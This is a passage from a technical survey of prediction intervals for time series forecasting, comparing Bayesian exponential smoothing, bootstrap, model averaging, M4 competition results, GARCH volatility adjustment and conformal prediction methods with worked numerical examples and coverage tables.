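The shocks follow a Student's t-distribution whose tails the model also estimates. Here γ is a growth coefficient, not the seasonal parameter above. The power ρ lets the trend fall between linear and exponential. If a series at a level of 100 grows by 5 a year, then at a level of 400 it grows by 5 with ρ = 0, by 10 with ρ = 0.5 and by 20 with ρ = 1. The power τ similarly lets the size of the shocks fall between the additive and multiplicative errors of ordinary smoothing models. The seasonal version replaces the local trend b with multiplicative seasonal factors.

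Because the model had so many parameters, Smyl and colleagues sampled the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the parameter values that, over time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They then simulated about 5,000 paths for each series in the M3 competition, a standard collection of 3,003 business and economic series.

The point forecasts had an average percentage error of 12.29%, against 13.07% for automatic exponential smoothing and 12.76% for the best method in the original competition. Long, Bergmeir and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing model*, later revised the model and wrote a faster sampler for it. The next table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals, with the rescaled interval score in brackets:

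| Series | Automatic exponential smoothing, formula | Smyl and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 79.2% (21.80) | 85.2% (17.38) | 89.2% (16.47) |
| Quarterly | 81.5% (7.99) | 78.4% (7.64) | 84.4% (7.19) |
| Monthly | 87.1% (5.17) | 87.3% (5.10) | 90.0% (5.22) |
| Other | 88.4% (10.93) | 92.9% (10.69) | 92.8% (10.51) |

Over all 3,003 series, coverage was 85.9% for the first version and 85.4% for the formula, so the Bayesian intervals were hardly better calibrated. But their interval score was 11% lower. Better point forecasts and shocks that grow with the level probably account for much of this reduction. Coverage clearly improved only in the yearly series, where some histories have just 14 observations.

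Long and colleagues attribute their wider intervals to allowing a larger range of tail weights for the Student's t-distribution. This change in one prior seems to have contributed noticeably to the improvement in coverage on the same data.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement over ordinary smoothing is due to Bayesian fitting. Smyl and colleagues also fitted a plain linear-trend model with both Bayesian methods and maximum likelihood. The Bayesian version did better on the yearly series, scoring 21.76 against 28.66, but worse on the longer series in the "other" group, scoring 12.96 against 11.37. Their own model scored 27.77 on the yearly series with maximum likelihood and 17.38 with Bayesian fitting, but poor optimisation could explain part of this large difference.

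Few studies seem to have compared Bayesian and bootstrap intervals on the same real series. Smyl and colleagues come close when they remark that simulated intervals from exponential smoothing and ARIMA were even narrower than the analytic ones, and worse. They give no figures and don't say whether the shocks were normal or resampled.

### What each interval promises

A 95% Bayesian interval contains the future value with exactly 95% probability, given the model, the prior and the data, for a series of any length. If we repeatedly drew parameters from the forecaster's prior and generated data from the model, the intervals would cover 95% of outcomes on average. Coverage isn't guaranteed to be 95% for any particular parameter value, as the AR(1) example with the wrong prior showed.

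A 95% bootstrap interval is supposed to cover 95% of outcomes whatever the parameters are, but the proofs hold only as the length of the series approaches infinity. For series of 25 observations, the evidence comes from simulations, and coverage was below 90% in several of the earlier experiments. Helske finds it somewhat questionable whether the bootstrap is generally applicable to time series, because of the boundary problem and the computation that refitting requires. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary autoregressions, where predictive roots and leave-one-out residuals brought coverage fairly close to the nominal level.

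In practice, Bayesians and non-Bayesians borrow from each other. Helske and Nyblom choose priors for their coverage in repeated samples, which is the standard used to judge bootstrap intervals. Martin and colleagues quote Clive Granger's 1986 remark that a good Bayesian beats a non-Bayesian, who in turn beats a bad Bayesian. Long and colleagues illustrate the effect of the prior by deliberately fitting a seasonal pattern to yearly data, which has none. With a prior that pulls unneeded seasonal effects towards zero, the average percentage error was 15.4%, compared with 15.0% for the model without seasons and 16.6% for the original model, which had a very wide prior.

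Neither method protects against a wrong model. An ordinary posterior measures parameter uncertainty as if the model were true, but the bootstrap can generate the artificial histories without assuming the model used for prediction, as in the count-data experiments described earlier. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* reports that this has essentially no drawback even when the model is right.

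### Computing time

The 1997 method took less than a minute per series on a Pentium computer. MCMC is much slower. Smyl and colleagues' sampler averaged 368 seconds per series, compared with 0.3 seconds for automatic exponential smoothing. At that rate, the whole M3 collection would take nearly 13 days on one processor core. Long and colleagues' sampler would need about nine hours at the average speeds they report.

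The comparison with a single fit is a little unfair to the samplers, because a refitting bootstrap needs many fits. Repeating the automatic smoothing procedure 1,000 times would take 300 seconds per series, close to the time the slower of the two samplers takes. A bootstrap is easier to spread over many processors, because its refits are independent, while each MCMC step depends on the one before. Both methods need checking. The forecaster has to confirm that the MCMC chain has converged and explored the whole posterior, and Helske points out that each bootstrap refit can stop at the wrong maximum of the likelihood.

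### Averaging over models

Bayesian forecasters can treat the choice of model as another unknown parameter. They give each model a prior probability, update it with the data, and draw a model according to these posterior probabilities before drawing its parameters and shocks. Suppose a model with a trend has a probability of 70% and forecasts 110, a model without one has a probability of 30% and forecasts 100, and both forecasts have a standard deviation of 5. The combined forecast is 107, with a variance of 25 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 10² = 46. The standard deviation rises to 6.8 because the two forecasts differ.

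The probabilities are hard to get because they depend strongly on each model's prior. To update them, the forecaster needs each model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over that model's prior. Suppose one model has an extra coefficient with a uniform prior, and the forecaster makes that prior 100 times as wide. The model's own forecasts barely change, but its odds against the other models fall by a factor of about 100, because most of the prior now covers values that fit badly. Flat priors without limits, such as the one that worked well for the autoregression, leave the odds undefined when models have different numbers of coefficients.

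Equal prior probabilities can also favor one forecast. If two of three candidate models are nearly identical, their shared forecast starts with two-thirds of the weight. Helske knows of no standard way to apply model averaging to time series, but mentions two simpler options, which are to take a plain average of the forecasts or to weight the models by Akaike's criterion. Under Akaike's criterion, two models whose scores differ by 2 get weights of 73% and 27%.

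A bootstrap can also include the choice of model by repeating the selection on every artificial history, as in the methods for an unknown number of lags. The share of paths from each model then depends on how often the selection rule picks it, and the forecaster doesn't need prior probabilities. But the histories themselves usually come from the model selected on the real data, which gives that model an advantage. The bootstrap and the Bayesian method are both limited to the models on the forecaster's list. With a long series, the posterior probability usually concentrates on the model that fits best, even if all of them are wrong. Martin and colleagues describe newer Bayesian methods that address this by building the forecast distribution from a measure of past forecast accuracy instead of the likelihood.

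## Coverage on real series: the M4 competition and model selection

Most of the experiments so far fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data. With real data, the forecaster has to choose the kind of model and may choose the wrong one, and the series may stop following that model once the forecast begins. The interval doesn't account for either risk when every path is simulated from one fitted model.

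### Choosing the model from the data

The post on freerangestats.info that lists five sources of forecast error also tests how much having to select a model worsens forecasts. The test uses 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, in which each change in the series depends on the previous change and the previous shock, both with coefficients of 0.5. Two models forecast the last ten observations of each series from the first 90. One had the correct form, so only its coefficients needed estimating. For the other, R's automatic procedure also chose the number of lags, shock terms and differences.

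With the correct form, the 80% and 95% intervals covered only slightly less than they should. With automatic selection, coverage was noticeably lower at both levels, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. The post suspects that the number of differences matters most here, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose the procedure decides against differencing and fits a model that uses y(t) − 0.9·y(t−1) in place of the change y(t) − y(t−1), but is otherwise correct. With normal shocks of variance 1, the 95% half-widths are:

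| Horizon | Correct model | Without differencing | Coverage without differencing, if centred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 95.0% |
| 3 | 6.57 | 6.04 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 10.20 | 8.56 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 16.56 | 11.29 | 81.8% |

Actual coverage would be lower still, because the forecasts would also drift back towards a mean that the series doesn't have.

Mistakes of this kind are common. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, generated series of 120 observations and applied the usual selection tools. Akaike's criterion found the right number of lags in 72% of the series from an AR(1) with coefficient 0.85, and in 53% of those from an autoregression with three lags. A standard test for differencing failed to rule out a random walk in about 70% of the AR(1) series. Lee and Scholtes then fitted wrong models on purpose. The coverage of the 80% formula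 intervals was:

| True process | Fitted model | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), 0.85 | AR(1) | 78.7% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| AR(1), 0.85 | three lags | 78.1% | 76.6% | 75.5% | 74.3% |
| AR(1), 0.85 | random walk | 79.6% | 82.9% | 85.9% | 91.6% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 78.3% | 75.5% | 72.9% | 67.5% |
| AR(1), 0.85 | AR(1), with forecasts one standard deviation too high | 59.5% | 68.0% | 68.8% | 68.7% |

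Including two unnecessary lags in the model does almost no harm. A wrong decision about differencing hardly matters one step ahead, but it makes the interval much too wide or too narrow ten steps ahead.

Repeating the selection on every artificial history includes some of this uncertainty in the paths, but the result still depends on the model that generates the histories. Gilda (2026) gives an extreme example in *tsbootstrap*, although for intervals for the mean of a series, not forecasts. For series with long memory, whose correlations fade too slowly for an ordinary autoregression, 90% intervals from the sieve bootstrap covered the true mean 22% of the time, even with 1,000 observations. Intervals from block bootstraps covered it 27% to 29% of the time.

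### From the M-Competition to M4

Forecasters have known for decades that real coverage falls short of the nominal level. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined 1,001 series from an early forecasting contest. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical value in the data used to fit the models, but much higher in the forecast period. This was true for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. The M3 results in the previous section show a smaller shortfall, with 90% formula intervals from exponential smoothing covering 85.4% of outcomes.

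In the 2018 M4 competition, the organisers asked entrants for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. Of the 100,000 series, 95% are yearly, quarterly or monthly, with horizons of 6, 8 and 18 periods respectively. Some yearly histories have only 13 observations. According to the organisers' page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, they ranked the intervals by a scaled interval score and also listed how far each method's coverage was from 95%. The scaled score is the interval score divided by the average absolute change in the history between the same season in consecutive years, or between consecutive observations if there are no seasons. If a yearly series changes by 5 on average, an interval 30 units wide scores 6 when it contains the outcome. If the outcome falls 2 units outside the interval, the score rises by 40 × 2/5 = 16.

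*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the two entries with the most accurate point forecasts also specified the 95% intervals remarkably well. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winner. The runner-up's intervals were far simpler. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019) explains that they were plain averages of the limits from three basic methods: repeating the last value, repeating the last value from the same season, and the theta method, which is close to simple exponential smoothing with half the historical trend added.

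Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, give detailed results for their entry, an average of simple autoregressive forecasts. To set the width of the intervals, they withheld the end of each training series and adjusted a multiplier until the intervals covered about 90% of the withheld values. After the competition they switched to the standard autoregressive formula with quantiles from Student's t-distribution, and added an allowance that shrinks as the series gets longer. They again used withheld training data to set the allowance.

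| Series | Scaled interval score, as submitted | Scaled interval score, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 30.20 | 25.77 |
| Quarterly | 9.85 | 8.71 |
| Monthly | 9.49 | 8.09 |
| All | 15.18 | 13.10 |

Overall coverage of the revised intervals was within half a percentage point of 95%. Coverage of the submitted intervals was within 0.7 points of 90%, four to six points below the 95% level used for scoring. This shortfall doesn't explain most of the difference in scores. With normal errors, submitting correct 90% intervals when 95% intervals are scored raises the expected score by only 6%, whereas the revision lowered the actual score by 14%. Castle and colleagues already knew how the entries had performed when they revised theirs, so the new score isn't comparable with those of other entrants.

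The runner-up's intervals and both versions from Castle and colleagues started from formulas, not simulated paths, so they don't show whether resampled residuals would have beaten normal quantiles. Some evidence comes from Castle and colleagues' residuals for 630,515 yearly and about two million quarterly observations. After rescaling, these follow the normal distribution closely between −2 and 2 and have fatter tails beyond. Resampling would therefore have corrected little on average for a one-step 95% interval, whose limits are at ±1.96. It could still have helped with individual skewed series, because pooling the residuals hides skewness in opposite directions.

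### Averaging the limits of several intervals

Wang and colleagues extended the runner-up's idea. They trained a model on 80,000 artificial series to predict how well each of eight methods would score, using 42 features such as the strength of the seasonal pattern. For each M4 series, they then averaged the interval limits from the methods with the best predicted scores. This beat each method used alone, as well as the plain average of all eight, at all levels from 80% to 99%. Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing were among the three methods selected most often. They point out that, unlike the entrants, they had access to the test data.

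Bayesian model averaging widens the interval when models disagree, but averaging their interval limits does not. In the example from the previous section, averaging the distributions of two models raised the standard deviation from 5 to 6.8, which gives an interval of roughly 107 ± 13.3. Averaging their limits with the same weights gives 107 ± 9.8, which is no wider than either model's own interval. The narrower interval is right if the models' errors largely cancel, and the wider one if one model is correct and the forecaster doesn't know which.

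### Breaks that the history may not contain

A simulated path can only contain the kinds of events that the fitted model and its residuals allow. Castle and colleagues imitate the yearly M4 series with a random walk in the logarithm, adding an extra shock of at least five times the usual standard deviation in about one year in a hundred. With a typical standard deviation of 6%, such a shock permanently raises the series by more than a third or lowers it by more than a quarter.

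Suppose a forecaster has 28 years of such data and wants a six-year forecast. The true probability of a large shock in the forecast period is about 6%. There is a 75% chance that the history contains no large shock, in which case resampling gives a future one a probability of zero. If the history contains exactly one, it is one of 28 residuals, and about 20% of the simulated paths will draw it at least once. A longer history would help only if large shocks kept occurring at the same rate.

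A break just before the forecast begins causes a different problem. An AR(1) with an intercept of 50 and a coefficient of 0.5 has a mean of 100. If the intercept rises to 60 in the last observed period and there is no other shock, the last observation is 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 110. The old model forecasts 50 + 0.5 × 110 = 105 for the next period, but the new expected value is 115, so every simulated path starts 10 units too low.

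Adding the last residual, which is 10, corrects the forecast exactly. But if that residual came from an ordinary shock, adding it doubles the variance of the one-step forecast error, so the 95% interval has to be 41% wider. Castle and colleagues compromise by adding half the recent residual, after capping it at two standard deviations. This improved their one-step forecasts at most frequencies, but with no clear gain for monthly and weekly series.

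### Calm and turbulent periods

The size of the shocks can also change while the rest of the model stays the same. Suppose the residuals are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in calm periods and 3 in turbulent ones, and turbulent periods make up a fifth of the time. Resampling from all the residuals together gives one-step 95% limits of about ±3.47 in both kinds of period.

| Period | Correct half-width | Half-width from shuffled residuals | Coverage |
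|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.96 | 3.47 | 99.9% |
| Turbulent | 5.88 | 3.47 | 75% |
| Average | | | 95% |

The average is right, but in turbulent periods the intervals miss 25% of outcomes, five times the intended 5%. More data would not help.

The remedy is to divide each residual by the standard deviation at the time. A residual of −4.5 from a turbulent period with a standard deviation of 3 becomes −1.5, as does a residual of −1.5 from a calm period with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster draws from these standardised residuals and multiplies each draw by the current standard deviation. McNeil and Frey standardised the residuals of daily returns in this way before fitting the tails.

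Since nobody observes the standard deviation, a volatility model has to estimate it. The most common one is GARCH, which updates the variance after every shock:

next variance = ω + a × (latest shock)² + b × (latest variance)

With ω = 0.1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the variance averages 1. If it is 1 now and the standardised residual drawn is 3 on one simulated path and −0.5 on another, the next variance is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.8 on the first path and 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.8 = 0.925 on the second. If the next standardised residual is 1 on both paths, the shocks are 1.34 and 0.96. Large shocks therefore cluster within each path, as they do in the data. The variance tends to return to its average, so an unusually calm or turbulent start affects near horizons more than distant ones.

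### Intervals from past forecast errors

A forecaster can also stop trying to model each source of error and measure their combined effect. Lee and Scholtes do this as follows:

1. Fit the model to a window of, say, 30 observations.
2. Forecast h steps ahead and record the error.
3. Move the window forward by one observation and repeat to the end of the data.
4. Add the quantiles of the recorded errors to the current forecast from the last 30 observations.

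With 120 observations and a window of 30, this gives 90 one-step errors and 81 ten-step errors. They include the effects of errors in the estimated coefficients and of a wrong model, because the model is fitted without the values it forecasts. If past forecasts were 2 units too high on average, the interval moves down by 2 units. The window has to stay the same length, because if it grew, the early errors would come from less accurate coefficient estimates than those used for the current forecast.

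Lee and Scholtes compared the formula with a version that combines normal quantiles with the mean and variance of these errors. For the biased AR(1), one-step coverage of the 80% intervals rose from 59.5% to 79.3%. Ten steps ahead, it rose from 67.5% to 72.8% when the fitted AR(1) should have been a random walk, and fell from 91.6% to 76.8% in the opposite case. With exponential shocks and the correct AR(1), using the errors' own quantiles lowered one-step coverage from 89.1% to 78.1%.

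This robustness makes the individual intervals less reliable. Judging from the reported standard errors, ten-step coverage for the correct AR(1) with normal shocks varied between series with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 7 for the formula. The 81 errors overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 81 independent ones. Lee and Scholtes recommend the method for samples of more than 120 observations. Even in long series, out-of-sample errors don't always work better than ordinary residuals. They improved the forecast distribution less for the exponential smoothing models that Zaborowski and colleagues tested.

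### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to this approach. In the simplest version, the forecaster fits a model to one part of the data, computes its absolute errors on another part, and uses one of those errors as the interval's half-width. With 99 held-out errors, a 90% interval uses the 90th smallest. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. The AR(1) section used the same argument for the largest of 30 shocks, but here it applies to forecast errors, so the model can be wrong and the errors can have any distribution. A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out errors.

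The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the errors would not change their joint probability. Independent errors from one distribution are exchangeable. Errors from a time series generally aren't, because their distribution can differ between calm and turbulent years, and each error can depend on the ones before it. This dependence is particularly clear in forecasts several steps ahead, since two consecutive 12-step errors share 11 future shocks.

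One response is to give recent errors more weight. With weights that fall by 1% per period, an error from 100 periods ago counts 37% as much as the latest. Another is to adjust the interval as outcomes arrive, which adaptive conformal inference does by changing the target level. For a 90% interval with a step size of 0.005, it raises the target to 90.45% after a miss and lowers it to 89.95% after a hit. One miss therefore offsets nine hits, so the target stops drifting only when a tenth of outcomes are misses. Quantile tracking works the same way but changes the width directly. Gilda's library offers adaptive conformal inference and weighting alongside the bootstrap, and accepts errors from any forecasting model.

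### Several steps ahead

Adaptive methods need feedback, but the outcome of a 12-month forecast takes 12 months to arrive. Wang and Hyndman (2024, revised November 2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, handle each horizon and each end of the interval separately. Their method tracks the quantile of past errors, adds a correction that grows when misses accumulate, and shifts both limits by a forecast of the next error. That forecast uses the relationship between errors from the same starting point. If the one-step forecast is too low, the two-step forecast probably will be too.

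They prove that long-run coverage at each horizon is at least the nominal level, however the series changes. For a finite number of forecasts n, the guaranteed shortfall is no more than

2 × (c·g(n) + h)/n

where c is a constant and g grows more slowly than n. With 12-step forecasts and 130 outcomes, the delay h alone allows a shortfall of 18 percentage points, so the guarantee means little for a typical monthly series. The experiments matter more.

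In one of them, 5,000 observations come from a stable autoregression with coefficients 0.8 and −0.5, and the fitted model has the correct form. All the intervals below covered 90% of outcomes on average. The correct widths assume normal shocks.

| Horizon | Correct 90% interval | Wang and Hyndman | Adaptive conformal inference, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.55 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 4.21 | 4.68 | 5.17 |
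| 3 | 4.24 | 4.86 | 5.32 |

Wang and Hyndman's intervals are 8% to 15% wider than necessary. The process generating this series does not change, so any adjustment of the width responds to chance. Wang and Hyndman emphasise that their coverage over 500 consecutive forecasts stayed closer to 90% than that of the formula intervals. But correct one-step intervals miss at random, so their coverage over 500 forecasts would vary with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A method that narrows its intervals after every hit can make coverage steadier than this without improving any single interval.

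Adaptive methods have more to correct on real series. Wang and Hyndman forecast monthly spending on eating out in Victoria with an average of three models. Intervals from simpler conformal methods covered too few outcomes from eight months ahead onwards. At 11 months, Wang and Hyndman's intervals covered 88.7% of outcomes, against 85.7% for adaptive conformal inference with its step size tuned on the test data. Their lowest coverage in any stretch of the test was 85%, against 70%, but they were 43% wider on average. For daily electricity demand in the same state, the formula intervals from a regression with ARIMA errors covered too many outcomes and were much wider than the conformal ones up to four days ahead, so formula intervals can also be too wide on real data.

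### Average coverage and coverage today

The guarantee applies to average coverage over time. If 5% of days are extremely hot and the intervals contain only half of the outcomes on those days, overall coverage is still 95% if they contain 97.4% of the outcomes on the other days. Wang and Hyndman warn electricity planners about this case. They also cite a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage in every situation unless its intervals are infinitely long on average.

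In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) forecast daily bike rentals with three pretrained networks. The networks' 80% intervals covered close to 80% of outcomes overall, but coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts sometimes fell below 60%, mainly in summer, when demand and errors are largest.

Their correction applies the volatility idea to a finished forecast. It divides each past error by the spread the network predicted, fits a GARCH-type model to the ratios, and multiplies the network's next spread by the result. If recent errors have been 1.5 times as large as predicted, the next interval becomes wider. The results below are for 80% intervals from Chronos forecasts of New York State electricity demand, one to four steps ahead. Local error is the typical distance of coverage from 80% over 100 consecutive forecasts.

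| Method | Average coverage | Local error | Median width relative to Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos's own quantiles | 76.2% | 8.0 points | 1.00 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 79.5% | 15.4 points | 1.36 |
| Quantile tracking | 79.9% | 11.9 points | 1.31 |
| EnbPI | 78.3% | 15.9 points | 1.34 |
| SPCI, which predicts the next error's quantiles from recent errors | 77.7% | 13.3 points | 1.26 |
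| Cho and Matteson | 80.0% | 5.7 points | 1.11 |

If misses were independent, the local error would be 4 points, so 5.7 is close to what a correct interval would achieve. The conformal methods improved average coverage but made local coverage worse. Across four datasets, three networks and three ranges of horizon, the volatility correction had the lowest local error in 34 of 36 cases. Quantile tracking beats SPCI in 32 of the 36 cases in Cho and Matteson's table, although they name SPCI as the best conformal method.

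Quantile tracking is slow because it ignores the size of a miss. Suppose an 80% interval has a half-width of 1.28 and the method widens it by 0.08 after each miss. If the standard deviation of the errors triples, the half-width has to reach 3.85, which takes at least 32 forecasts. A GARCH model responds to the first large error in proportion to its square. Part of the volatility correction's advantage may also come from keeping the network's predicted spread, which already varies with the season. Conformal methods that started from the same spread might also have done better.

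The correction also relies on a volatility model, which can be wrong. Its advantage shrank at the 95% level and longer horizons, and adaptive conformal inference became competitive for Colorado River flow. For bike rentals 9 to 16 days ahead, the corrected intervals covered about 85% and were wider than the networks' own.

Forecasters can calibrate intervals separately for the situations they care about. *pintervals* describes a conformal method that divides the held-out errors into groups, such as hot days and all other days, and computes a half-width for each. If the errors within a group are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee holds for that group. A 95% interval for hot days needs at least 19 past errors from hot days, and many more for the width to be stable.

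Conformal intervals also come one horizon at a time, so they don't determine the interval for a 12-month total or the probability of crossing a threshold. For a total, the forecaster can record past errors in forecasting 12-month totals and calibrate those directly. For other questions, the forecaster can keep the errors from each past starting date together. If forecasts made last January were too low by 3, 5 and 4 units over the next three months, adding 3, 5 and 4 to the current forecasts gives one path. Paths from neighbouring starting dates are nearly identical, so a short history yields few distinct paths. The forecaster can instead simulate as many paths as needed from the fitted model, then adjust their values at each horizon to match the calibrated interval while keeping their ranks. The interval widths then come from past forecast errors, but the dependence between horizons still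 comes from the model.
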